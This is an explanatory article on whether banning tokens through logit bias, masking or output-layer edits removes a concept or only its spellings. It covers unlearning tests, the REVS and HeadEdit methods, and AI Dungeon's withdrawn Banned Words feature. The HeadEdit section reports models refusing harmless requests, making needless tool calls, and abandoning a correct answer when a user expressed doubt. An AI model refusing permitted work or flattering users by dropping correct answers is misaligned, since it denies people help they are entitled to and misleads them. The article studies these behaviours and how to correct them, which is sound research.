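# Does suppressing tokens remove concepts or only their surface spellings?

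## What are tokens, concepts and the places where a model can be edited?

A large language model continues a text one token at a time. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a sampling program uses those scores to pick the next token. Token suppression lowers the scores of chosen tokens so much that the program almost never picks them. Developers use it to keep particular words out of a model's text. In *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, the game company Latitude explained how it let players ban words from the adventures a model wrote for them.

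In an example OpenAI gives developers, a model has to finish the sentence "To make soup, you'll need a" after the developer has put the strongest available penalty on "pot", with and without a space in front. The model might then write "saucepan", which tells a cook much the same thing. The penalty blocks "pot" without changing whatever made a cooking vessel the likely continuation.

Besides suppressing tokens, there are two other kinds of method for trying to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous knowledge from a model. Unlearning is further training that aims to make the model behave as if it had never seen chosen material. Representation editing changes the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. To compare the three, we need to know where in the model each one acts.

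### From a sentence to the next token

Latitude used the sentence "The capital of France is" to explain GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with an identification number. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and frequent strings get their own token. "Paris" is token 40313, and " Paris", with a space in front, is token 6342. The rarer " paris", in lower case, has no token of its own, so the tokenizer splits it into " par" and "is". The three spellings of the city therefore use four different tokens, and the token numbers are unrelated.

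The model then looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, and finds a list of numbers there. This list is the starting point of the hidden state, the list of numbers that carries the model's processing at one position in the text. In the smaller version of GPT-2 that Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, examined, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and each hidden state has 768 numbers. The state passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. One part of the layer (attention) brings in information from other positions, and another part (the feed-forward network) works on each position alone. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, layer ℓ computes

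hidden state after ℓ = hidden state before ℓ + attention update + feed-forward update.

The output layer comes after the last layer and holds one list of weights for each token in the vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls it the unembedding matrix. The model rescales the final hidden state and multiplies it by these weights to get one raw score per token, called the logit. A token's logit is high when its weights and the hidden state point in similar directions.

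Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the differences between logits matter. When Latitude asked GPT-3 for the capital of France in a question-and-answer format, " Paris" got 41% and "par" 13%. That ratio of about three to one corresponds to a gap of about 1.15 between the two logits. The sampling program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and the whole process starts again with a text that is one token longer.

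Much of a model's processing of meaning happens before the output layer. Geva and colleagues took individual vectors that the feed-forward layers add to the hidden state and computed which tokens each vector raises. One vector in GPT-2 raised "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Graduate students then looked for patterns among the 30 tokens that each sampled vector raised most. They matched about 37% of these tokens in GPT-2 to a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. The researchers think 37% is an underestimate because the students saw the tokens without context. The result suggests that, in the soup example, the updates that raise "pot" may also raise related words, so "saucepan" would already have a fair score before anyone penalises "pot".

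### What counts as a concept

A surface form is one particular way of writing something, including its spelling, inflection, script and language. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that "computer" and "PC" can express the same thing but compete for probability, because the total is fixed. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives each answer a set of synonyms, so that "whirlpool bath" shares a set with "bath" and "bathtub", and defines the probability of the concept as the sum over the set. A multiple-choice test that looks at only one string per answer can therefore mark a model wrong when most of its probability is on the right concept but spread over several strings.

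Besides using synonyms, a model can describe a thing without naming it or use it in a chain of reasoning. A workable definition of a concept is the information that lets a model recognise, reason about and express something across many surface forms.

Not everyone will accept this definition, because philosophers have long disagreed about what concepts are. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, list three main candidates: representations in the mind, abilities (such as telling cats from other things and drawing inferences about cats), and abstract objects such as the meanings of words. They doubt that the dispute is only about terminology, since each answer comes with a different view of how to study minds. Researchers who work on language models are split in a similar way, and the split matters in practice because an engineer trying to delete a concept would have to delete something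 different under each definition.

One view treats a concept as a direction in the model's hidden states. To find the direction for harmful requests, a researcher runs harmful and harmless prompts through the model, averages the hidden states of each group and subtracts one average from the other. How far a new hidden state extends along this direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and shifting the state along it changes what the model writes. But a direction that works in one setting often fails in another. For example, a direction found using blunt requests may work poorly on requests framed as role-play. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to solve this problem in *Do You CARE to Generalize?* and suggest two possible causes. The direction may have captured something that merely accompanied the concept in the first setting, or the model may encode the concept differently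 in different settings. In the second case, deleting one direction removes the concept in some contexts but not in others.

Researchers often look for a concept's direction with a probe, a small separate classifier trained to read the concept off the hidden states. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but the model may not use it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reviews earlier work by Elazar and colleagues, who tested for use by deleting the direction a probe had found and measuring whether the model's performance changed.

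A concept can also be defined more concretely, as a set of facts. In *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025) define the concept "Harry Potter" as every triplet of subject, relation and object in which Harry Potter appears, such as (Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort). This definition makes the target explicit, and researchers can test it fact by fact. As they acknowledge, it leaves out know-how, such as how to make a bomb. It is also unclear which facts belong in the set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that should forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, as retold by Margolis and Laurence, raised a related worry about human minds. Most people believe that wild zebras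 don't wear overcoats, although they have never considered the matter. If a model can similarly work out a fact on demand, there may be no stored copy to erase.

The remaining reading treats a concept as an ability, usually the ability to answer questions. WMDP, a set of test questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, measures unlearning this way, with a lower score counting as success. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) uses the model's ability to tell whether a bioweapons specialist or a novice wrote a text, and trains the model to write more like the novice. Abilities are what matter to someone worried about misuse, but a low score can come from missing knowledge, a habit of refusing or general damage to the model.

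### Four places to intervene

An engineer can act at four points on the path from text to token:

- At the sampling step, a developer adds a fixed number to a token's logit before the draw (a logit bias) or filters the candidates, and the model itself stays as it was.
- At the output layer, an engineer alters the weights that produce the logits of chosen tokens, so that every hidden state gives those tokens a different score.
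- Further training changes weights throughout the model, for instance by gradient ascent, which runs the usual training objective in reverse on the unwanted material.
- In the hidden states, researchers push the numbers for unwanted material towards a random vector, or turn down features that they have found with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into many parts, some of which match recognisable concepts.

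The sampling step is the easiest place to reach when the provider allows it. In *I Tried to Make AI Writing Sound Human by Banning AI Words*, the software developer Schmalbach found in July 2026 that nine OpenAI models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 rejected the logit bias setting. He also found that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, listed 115 models that accept it. He notes that the bias does not change the model's weights or knowledge.

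The place where a method acts on a model does not determine what the method achieves. *SoK*, a survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), therefore sorts methods by whether they are intended to remove information from the model or to suppress it, so that the model does not express it. The survey classes gradient ascent as an attempt at removal, but collects evidence that in practice it may only suppress information.

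### Three tests of removal

The weakest claim about removal is that the model does not produce the content when someone asks for it plainly. The plain-question test checks only this claim. Yoon and colleagues observe that most evaluations of unlearning in language models are of this kind, using a fixed set of questions and counting unlearning as successful if the reference answers do not appear. A token ban can pass this test, and so can a model that refuses every question. Blanket refusal will score especially well if the metric rewards low overlap with the reference answers.

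A stricter test, the other-forms test, requires that the model not reveal the thing in any other form, whether by synonym, description, another language or the answer to a reworded question. Yamashita and colleagues formally require that, for every possible prompt, if the prompt does not already contain a fact about the target, the prompt and response together must not contain it either. They concede that nobody can check this for arbitrary prompts, so they instead describe the target and see whether the model names it, then name the target and see whether the model supplies its attributes. A model can therefore fail the other-forms test but never conclusively pass it. Failures are fairly easy to find. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment by Schwarzschild and colleagues on a model after gradient ascent. Given a full question from the forgotten material, the model typically invented an answer,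 but given only part of the question, it could still produce the correct one.

Unlike the other tests, the retrained-reference test compares the model with another model. Yoon and colleagues give the standard definitions. Let D be all the training data. The forget set F is the part whose influence should disappear, and the retain set R is the rest of D. The retrained reference is a model trained from the start on R alone. Because training involves chance, the exact definition requires the models produced by unlearning to have the same distribution as the models produced by training on R. The approximate definition requires only that some distance between the two distributions stays below a tolerance τ. Researchers may measure that distance on the models' weights or on their behaviour.

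A definition of removal should require a model's internals, as well as its outputs, to match those of a model that never learned the material, because weights can retain traces that the outputs don't show. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference model of the same design on only the English. They then tuned the bilingual model to copy the reference's outputs in both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly. But when they trained both models on Korean text for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it far faster. A network that started from random weights and was also trained to copy the reference learned Korean about as slowly as the reference did, so the bilingual model's head start must have come from its old weights.

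A network can stop outputting a feature while still representing it internally. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, showed this in toy networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. They trained the networks to stop reconstructing one feature, and detection of that feature from the output fell to 0.505, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Restoring a single number, the output's bias, to its earlier value raised detection to 0.815. The signal was expected to survive because they had frozen the part of the network that forms the internal representation. When they let that part train at the full rate as well, restoring the bias no longer helped. The result is weak evidence of how often this happens in large models, but it shows that a feature's absence from the output is not sufficient evidence that the feature was removed.

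Passing the hardest test does not guarantee passing the others. A model that matches its retrained reference perfectly may still answer the plain question, because a document outside the forget set contained the same fact. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) uses Spiderman as an example. A developer can remove every copyrighted picture of him from the training data and retrain, but the new model may still produce a figure that resembles him, since it generalises from the remaining data. Retraining fully meets a request to delete those pictures, but not a request for a model that cannot produce Spiderman.

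## What does suppressing a token at the output layer change?

*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta et al., 2026) represents a logit bias as a list of numbers, δ, with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The next token's probabilities are softmax(ℓ + δ), where ℓ is the logits the model computes from the prompt and the text so far. The list is the same at every step, whatever the text is about. A ban on a single token v sets δ to −B for v and zero for every other token.

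### What happens to the other tokens

Let S be the sum of exp(zⱼ) over the vocabulary, so that token i starts with probability p(i) = exp(zᵢ)/S. The bias multiplies exp(zᵥ) by exp(−B) and leaves every other term alone. The sum therefore shrinks to S × [1 − p(v)(1 − exp(−B))], and any other token i ends up with

p′(i) = p(i) / [1 − p(v)(1 − exp(−B))].

The divisor doesn't depend on i, so every other token's probability grows by the same factor, and the ratio between any two of these probabilities doesn't change. Suppose that, in the soup example, the model gives "pot" 50%, "saucepan" 10% and "bowl" 2%. A hard ban on "pot" (a very large B) doubles the other two, to 20% and 4%, and "saucepan" is still five times as likely as "bowl". The ban therefore makes near-synonyms such as "saucepan" more likely instead of discouraging them.

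A hard ban is also the smallest change that keeps the token out, if we measure change by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution r lies from another, p:

KL(r‖p) = Σᵢ r(i) log[r(i)/p(i)].

Let q be the distribution after a hard ban, so that q(i) = p(i)/(1 − p(v)) for every token except v. For any distribution r that gives v no probability, we can replace p(i) by (1 − p(v))q(i) and get

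KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) + log[1/(1 − p(v))].

The last term is the same for every r, and the first is zero only when r equals q, so q is the closest. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result for any set of permitted tokens, and an appendix to *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) also derives it. The last term measures how far the ban moves the distribution at that step. It is about 0.01 if the banned token had a probability of 1%, and 4.6 if it had 99%.

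Banning "pot" changes the model's output distribution less than any method that also made "saucepan" less likely. This is useful to a developer who wants to remove one word and keep the rest of the model's style, but it is also why the ban does not remove the concept.

### GPT-3 without "Paris"

We can check the formula against a real model using Latitude's experiment with GPT-3. Latitude prompted the model with "What is the capital of France?" and set the temperature to zero, so the program always chose the most probable token. The figures below are log probabilities (natural logarithms), so a number closer to zero means a more likely token.

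| Token | No bias | −1 on " Paris", reported | −1 on " Paris", by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| " Paris" | −0.883 | −1.606 | −1.581 |
| "par" | −2.036 | −1.722 | −1.733 |
| " France" | −3.955 | −3.661 | −3.652 |
| " The" | −3.971 | −3.664 | −3.668 |
| " fr" | −4.022 | −3.757 | −3.719 |

With " Paris" at 41%, the divisor is 0.739, so every other token should gain 0.303. The reported gains range from 0.26 to 0.31. Latitude doesn't comment on the gaps, which may come from small numerical differences between two calls to the same model. " Paris" is still the most likely token, at 20% against 18% for "par", so GPT-3 gives the same answer as before.

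A bias of −10 divides the odds of " Paris" by about 22,000. The formula then makes "par" the most likely token, at 22%. As predicted, GPT-3 answered " paris", the same word without its capital letter.

Latitude next penalised "par" as well, and GPT-3 answered "France is a country". (The printed code for this call has −1 for " Paris" where the text has −10. The text must be right, since at −1 " Paris" would still have been the most likely token by a wide margin.) With both tokens suppressed, the formula gives " France" 4.2% and " The" 4.1%, so the program picked the opening of a wrong answer on a lead of less than a tenth of a percentage point. Latitude describes this as the answer GPT-3 gives when it has no high probability for a variant of " Paris". That is true of the probabilities after the penalties, but the penalties didn't change the model's own logits, which still give a combined 54%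 to the two tokens that start the city's name.

### How a ban affects the rest of the text

The sampling program adds the bias only after GPT-3 has computed the hidden state, so the ban doesn't change the model's computation at the first step of the answer.

The ban affects later steps only through the token that the program picks and feeds back. Once the program has picked " France", the model computes the next hidden state from an answer that begins with "France", so the computation differs from the run without the ban from then on. If the program would never have picked a banned token anyway, the text at temperature zero is identical, and so is every hidden state.

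That single channel can still matter a good deal. Reddy and colleagues studied models that have to answer in JSON, a data format with strict punctuation, while a program bans every token that would break the format. They asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and give only the final answer in JSON. The model would normally have begun with ordinary prose, so the permitted tokens had almost no probability at the start, and the program had to force them. The model answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it first wrote a draft without the restriction and then produced the JSON with the draft in view, it correctly answered 14.

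On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score of a model with one billion parameters also rose, from 15.2% under the format ban to 39.0% without it. Some of that gain probably comes from having room to work through the steps. But the weights were the same in both conditions, so the lower score did not measure what the model could do. For the same reason, a wrong answer under a token ban is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

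### Banning a word is not the same as asking for texts without it

Masking a word at each generation step produces a different distribution of texts than generating without the mask and discarding every text that contains the word.

Suppose a recipe can begin in two ways. Opening A has a 60% probability and leads to the word "pot" 90% of the time. Opening B has a 40% probability and leads to "pot" 10% of the time. Neither opening contains the word, so banning "pot" doesn't affect the first step, and A keeps its 60% probability. The ban takes effect only later, when the model would have written "pot" and has to write something else.

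Now take the texts without "pot" and ask how many began with A. The model writes a text that starts with A and avoids the word with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and one that starts with B and avoids it with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. A's share is 0.06/0.42, or 14%. This is conditioning, in the sense of probability theory, on the string's absence. To achieve it token by token, the program would have to look ahead:

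p(i | clean) = p(i)h(i) / Σⱼ p(j)h(j),

where h(i) is the probability that a text continuing with token i stays free of the banned string to the end. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that masking and conditioning can differ, with an example much like this one. Their second opening has a 40% chance under masking and about 6% under conditioning.

Most of this research comes from people who want models to write valid code or data, and they have found that the gap between masked and correct probabilities can be large even in tiny cases. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026), a model writes three random binary digits and must produce exactly one 1. The strings 001, 010 and 100 should each come up a third of the time. Masking gives 100 a half and the other two a quarter each, because half of the strings start with 1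 and the mask then forces all of them to end in 00. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example in which one of 17 valid strings gets half of the probability instead of one seventeenth.

Reddy and colleagues' equation for whole texts shows where the distortion comes from. Applied to a hard ban on one token, it gives every text without v the probability

q(text) = p(text) / Πₜ [1 − pₜ(v)],

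where pₜ(v) is the banned token's probability at step t. Each step at which v was likely makes the divisor smaller and the text more probable. Masking therefore gives its biggest boost to the texts that came closest to using the word. In the recipe example, the clean continuations of A had 6% between them and now share 60%, a tenfold increase, while those of B grow only from 36% to 40%.

A developer who bans "pot" gets many recipes that lead up to the word and then switch to another at the last moment. Conditioning on the word's absence would give mostly recipes in which a pot never came up. That is a little closer to avoiding the subject, but it still works on strings. *AdapTrack* (2025) states that conditioning, by definition, preserves the original model's relative odds between any two permitted texts. A text that describes Paris as the French capital on the Seine without naming it therefore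 becomes no less likely relative to any other text that omits the name.

A developer can condition exactly by letting the model finish every text and discarding those that contain the word. In the recipe example this discards 58% of the texts, and the share grows with the length of the text and the frequency of the word. A fixed logit bias can't achieve the same result with less computation, because h(i) depends on all the preceding text. Cohen and colleagues extend this point to any goal that a developer can express as a reward. The ideal correction to a token's logit depends on the prompt and the text so far, so a fixed list of biases can match it only if the pattern of corrections across tokens is the same in every context.

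### Editing the weights instead

A logit bias is a setting in the sampling program, so the model can produce the suppressed word again if someone runs it without that setting. An engineer with access to the weights can try to make the suppression permanent.

If the engineer deletes the output layer's row of weights for "pot" and shortens the vocabulary by one, the token drops out of the sum. This is equivalent to the hard ban derived above, except that the ban is stored in a different place.

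Filling the row with zeros instead is risky because it makes the token's logit, the product of that row and the final hidden state, 0 at every step. Only the differences between logits matter, so 0 may be low or high relative to the others. If all the other logits at some step are near −50, the token that the engineer meant to suppress becomes almost certain.

Some models, such as GPT-2, use one matrix both to look up incoming tokens and to score outgoing ones. Overwriting the row for "pot" in such a model also changes what the layers receive when a user types "pot". The edit therefore damages how the model processes the word as input, whereas a logit bias affects only the output. The damage is limited to one spelling, because other frequent spellings of "pot" have their own rows, as does "saucepan". An engineer who wants to change only the output has to give the model two separate copies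 of the matrix first.

#### REVS

Other methods leave the output matrix unchanged and use it to guide edits to earlier layers. They build on the finding by Geva and colleagues that feed-forward layers add vectors to the hidden state, each of which raises the scores of particular tokens. An engineer can look for vectors that raise the scores of the tokens in a private email address and alter them.

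Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, did this for email addresses, web addresses and social security numbers. From each sensitive string they picked the two rarest tokens, on the grounds that nobody can reconstruct the string without them. They then looked for vectors that were both strongly active on the prompt and strongly associated with a target token t. Each edit takes three steps. With U for the output matrix and n for the vector, they

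- compute the score that the vector gives every token, s = Un,
- replace the target token's score in s with a low value,
- convert the altered scores back into a vector, n* = U⁺s.

U⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which maps tens of thousands of scores back to a few thousand numbers as accurately as possible. Because this mapping is inexact, the method keeps lowering the value until the token has dropped far enough in the vector's ranking.

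On Llama-3-8B, the edits had an efficacy score of 99% for social security numbers, 78% for web addresses and 60% for email addresses. The score reaches 100% when at least one of the two tokens is no longer among the hundred most probable. The lower figures are more realistic because the model learned the web and email addresses during its original training, whereas the researchers deliberately trained it on the social security numbers.

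The edits also impaired the model's recall of data it was supposed to keep. It could still complete 82% of the social security numbers in that data, 66% of the email addresses and only 31% of the web addresses. REVS nevertheless beat all six rival methods on a combined score for forgetting the targeted data and keeping the rest. Ashuach and colleagues say they aim to stop the model from generating particular token sequences, which they distinguish from erasing conceptual knowledge.

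#### Output Vector Editing

Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, edit the same kind of vector with a single equation. Let W be the output matrix with one column uₜ per token. To change the score that a vector gives token t by an amount δₜ, and ideally no other score, they add

Δ = δₜ (WWᵀ)⁻¹uₜ

to the vector. This is the least-squares solution, the one that comes nearest to the request. It doesn't get all the way there. The fraction of the requested change that actually happens is

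cₜ = uₜᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹uₜ,

which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the token and the output matrix. In OLMo-7B, an open model, a vector has 4,096 numbers and the output matrix has 50,304 columns, so no edit to the vector can set every token's score independently. The fractions cₜ add up to 4,096 over all columns, which makes the average about 8%. The rest of the request spills over onto other tokens, above all those whose output weights resemble the target's.

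The main difference between a logit bias and an edit inside the model is that with a logit bias, the sampling program can change one token's score without changing any others. An edit inside the model generally changes other scores too, because the model computes them all from the same short list of numbers.

The fraction predicts quite well where the method fails. Hakimi and colleagues try to reverse a vector's support for the token and make it twenty times as large, but the support turns negative only if cₜ exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. They tested 634 passages of 20 tokens that OLMo-7B reproduces from their openings. A passage counted as recoverable if any of 21 attempts, using several ways of choosing tokens, produced text close to the original. In the version that edits at one position per passage, all 28 passages with a typical fraction below 5% remained recoverable, compared with 43%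 of the 256 passages with a fraction of 20% or more.

The full version of Output Vector Editing picks the positions in each passage where an edit is likely to be most effective. With five vector updates per passage, it left 24% of the passages recoverable, compared with 32% for REVS, which made 376 updates on average. With twenty updates, it left only 2% recoverable. But REVS did better on all three of the other models. On Llama2-7B, for example, REVS left 14% recoverable, while Output Vector Editing left 58% with five updates and 18% with twenty.

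The damage to OLMo-7B shows up when it has to predict the suppressed tokens in other text. The researchers tested it on sentences that needed the same tokens and that it had continued correctly before the edit. Five updates per passage spoiled 19% of these predictions and twenty spoiled 53%, compared with 4% for REVS. In one of the worst cases, the edited model could no longer continue the name of the law firm Mishcon de Reya after "Mishcon", because "de" had been a target in an unrelated passage. The edit suppressed a common piece of spelling even where it stood for something else, which is different from forgetting a concept.

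The effects of the edits also accumulate. After 100 passages with five updates each, OLMo-7B's perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) rose from 16.6 to about 69 on average, though the result varied greatly with the order of the edits. With REVS, perplexity was below 19 after the same 100 passages.

Hakimi and colleagues' test compares an output with the original wording, so a good paraphrase of the passage counts as a success. The test therefore can't show that the underlying information has been removed, and they don't claim to remove it.

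### Where the output layer ends

*HeadEdit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that an edit at the output can also be an edit to the model's internal representations, although the methods discussed so far suggest that the two are separate.

They wanted to correct habits such as refusing harmless requests. For each habit they collected pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompt, took the difference between the final hidden states of each pair, and found the few directions (at most eight) along which these differences varied most. If V holds those directions as columns, the method replaces the final hidden state h with

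h′ = (I − αVVᵀ)h,

where I is the identity matrix and α sets the strength. At α = 1 the part of h that lies along the chosen directions disappears. The logits are then

z′ = W(I − αVVᵀ)h,

with W now holding one row per token. We can put the brackets around either pair of factors. Read one way, the engineer has edited the hidden state and left the output matrix alone. Read the other way, the hidden state is untouched and the output matrix has become W(I − αVVᵀ). The numbers are identical, and He and colleagues choose the second description because they implement and analyse the method at the output layer.

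Any linear edit of the final hidden state h is also an edit of the output matrix, but some edits of the output matrix can't be reproduced by changing h. Banning one token is an example, because it changes only that token's score. Output Vector Editing shows how poorly a change to a few thousand numbers reproduces this effect. HeadEdit's correction instead affects scores across the whole vocabulary and varies with the prompt, because it depends on how far h extends along the chosen directions.

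He and colleagues tested three habits in three models, and accuracy rose in all nine combinations. Qwen3-4B answered 72% of harmless requests, up from 57%, and refused unsafe requests as often as before. Its rate of needless calls to external tools such as calculators fell from 98% to 53%, but its rate of necessary calls also fell, from nearly 100% to 81%. Random directions had almost no effect, even when the researchers scaled them to change the logits by the same amount, so the result depends on which directions the method removes.

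They found that before the edit, Qwen3-4B called a tool almost every time, whether it needed one or not. Yet a probe on the final hidden state could distinguish tasks that needed a tool from those that didn't with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The information had reached the last hidden state but made hardly any difference to what the model wrote.

HeadEdit acts as late in the computation as a token ban does. Computation at later positions uses the states that feed into each layer, not the final state that HeadEdit changes, so the edit can affect those positions only through the token that the program picks. He et al. apply it only at the first position of an answer. In one example, Gemma-3-4B had correctly named Afghanistan as the country that borders Iran, Pakistan and China, among others. When the user expressed doubt, the unedited model apologised and switched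 to Russia. With the edit, the model kept Afghanistan as its answer.

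## Can a ban keep even the word itself out of the text?

A logit bias applies to token IDs, and several IDs can stand for the same word. A model can also build the word from smaller tokens. To keep "pot" out of a recipe, a developer therefore has to block every ID for the word and every combination of smaller tokens that spells it.

### How many token sequences spell one word?

In *How do I use logit bias to ban phrases*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone tried to ban "assume" from GPT-3.5 Turbo without success. One problem was that the token numbers came from an older model's tokenizer. In the right vocabulary, " assume" with a leading space is token 9855, "assume" without the space is 46151, and " Assume" is 63297. "Assume" at the start of a text has no token of its own, so the tokenizer builds it from 5733 and 3972.

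Even a single spelling can correspond to many token sequences. A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps between them, and each gap either is or isn't a boundary between two tokens. That gives up to 2^(n−1) ways to split the string. "Pot" has four (pot, p|ot, po|t and p|o|t), and the nine letters of "catatonic" have up to 256. The real number is usually lower because every piece has to be in the vocabulary. "Hello, world" could have 2,048 splits, but *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) counts 78. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, counted 52 for the word "Tokens" in Llama 2. (Six letters allow only 32, so the count presumably includes the space marker that Llama 2's tokenizer puts in front of a word.)

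A tokenizer always splits the same text in the same way, called the canonical split, and models normally see only canonical splits in training. *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (Phan, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a vocabulary of "A", "B" and "AA". The tokenizer joins two neighbouring As into "AA" whenever it can, so in the training data the token "A" never comes before another A. A perfectly trained model would therefore give the token sequence A|A a probability of zero.

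Real models come close to this, with exceptions. For "Tokens", Geh and colleagues found nearly all of the probability on the canonical split. But Gemma, an open model from Google, gave slightly more probability to " tongue|less" (52%) than to the canonical " tong|uel|ess" (47%). They also found that longer generated texts are more likely to contain at least one non-canonical split, and that these splits occur mostly in code and in languages other than English.

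A ban can make a rare split likely where the model was almost certain of the word, because removing the canonical token scales up the probabilities of all the others. Suppose the canonical token has a probability of 99.9% and the first piece of another split has 0.05%. After the ban, that piece has 50%. GPT-3 did much the same when " Paris" was banned, writing " paris" in two pieces. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) reports that models hardly ever used unusual splits when a program allowed any split of a permitted string. But those models could also use the canonical split, which a ban takes away, so the result doesn't show that a developer can ignore rare splits when banning a word.

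*Using logit bias to define token probability*, an earlier OpenAI help page, said that a logit bias of −100 on the tokens for "time", with and without a space, would "ban them from appearing in the completion". OpenAI now says that −100 strongly discourages those tokens, but that a model may still capitalize the word differently or piece it together from other tokens.

### Banning the pieces as well

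Banning the pieces too blocks words that nobody wanted to ban. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a tokenizer may split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" blocks every word that the tokenizer starts with that token. Banning a later piece has the same problem. Token 3972, the second half of "Assume", is also the second half of "presume".

A token ban that stops every split of "pot" must include at least one of the single-letter tokens "p", "o" and "t", because the model could otherwise write the word as p|o|t. The model would then lose a letter token it may need for initials, formulas and unusual names.

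Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, tried something close to this with Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using a list of forbidden words. They took 194 Italian cards and banned every token that matches the start of a forbidden word's stem or starts with the whole stem. This blocked an average of 469 tokens per card, out of about 262,000. One card's list included the phrase "per la miseria" ("what a misery"). Because the phrase contains "per" and "la", the program blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions, "larghezza" (width) and the English " permitting".

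The broad ban kept the words out. Gemma-3-4b used a forbidden word verbatim in 52% of its descriptions with no restriction, in 2.6% when the prompt listed the words, and in none under the ban. But these descriptions were limited to 30 words, and the ban would affect a model's choice of tokens far more often in a long story.

### Banned Words in AI Dungeon

Latitude built the Banned Words feature of its text adventure game, AI Dungeon, on logit bias when GPT-3 was about six months into its beta. One of Latitude's examples is "suddenly", which some players wanted to ban because it tended to come just before their character died. The program searched GPT-3's vocabulary for the word in any capitalisation, with and without a space, and gave a bias of −100 to each of the three tokens it found: " suddenly", " Suddenly" and "Suddenly". If a banned word consisted of several tokens, the program also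 lowered the score of the first one. Latitude acknowledged that this might block some acceptable but rare words, and was working on the problem.

Latitude later withdrew the feature and gave its reasons in AI Dungeon's *What happened to Banned Words?*. A player who banned "car" could still get "Car", and might lose "cartoon", "carry" and "scar". (Those longer words are lost only if the tokenizer builds them from the token "car".) Most players didn't know how tokens work and were frustrated when banned words kept turning up. Newer models had also stopped supporting logit bias, so the list had no effect on them.

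Some players had also used the feature to avoid whole topics, such as witchcraft, or to keep modern technology out of a historical fantasy. Latitude replaced it with written instructions to the model, and advised players to describe what they wanted instead of what they didn't, since a model told not to think about a blue banana may have trouble leaving it out. Unlike a list of tokens, an instruction can refer to a topic, but the model won't necessarily follow it.

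### Which models still accept a logit bias

The setting has since become less widely available. OpenAI's developer reference *Create chat completion* still includes it, with a warning that support varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. In 2025, Microsoft listed it as unsupported for all the reasoning models on its Azure service.

Nine OpenAI models rejected the setting in July 2026, and Schmalbach found that Anthropic's interface doesn't offer it. The 115 models that OpenRouter listed as accepting it include open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K3 and Gemma 4, along with OpenAI's older GPT-4o, which OpenAI plans to shut down on 14 January 2027. The tests predate GPT-6, but the setting is increasingly a feature of open-weight models, and anyone who runs those can change the logits anyway.

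A provider's listing doesn't guarantee that a ban works. One provider of a Qwen model advertised support and then rejected every request that used it. A provider of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, accepted a ban of −100 and ignored it. Schmalbach therefore tested each route with a hard ban before relying on it. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, the hard ban removed every word on his list, but the model then repeated the same text until it hit the length limit. With a milder bias of −8, the listed words appeared 180 times in the rewritten articles, down from 264 in the originals.

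### Waiting for the whole string

A string ban checks the text instead of the tokens. After each step, a program joins the tokens into text and searches it for the forbidden strings, so it makes no difference how the tokenizer would have split them. With a ban on "catatonic", the sampler that Paech and colleagues built works as follows:

1. The model writes "cat", and the program does nothing, because the word could still become "catalogue".
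2. The model adds "atonic", and the program finds the banned word in the text.
3. The program goes back to the position where the word began, lowers the probability of "cat" at that position only, and draws again.
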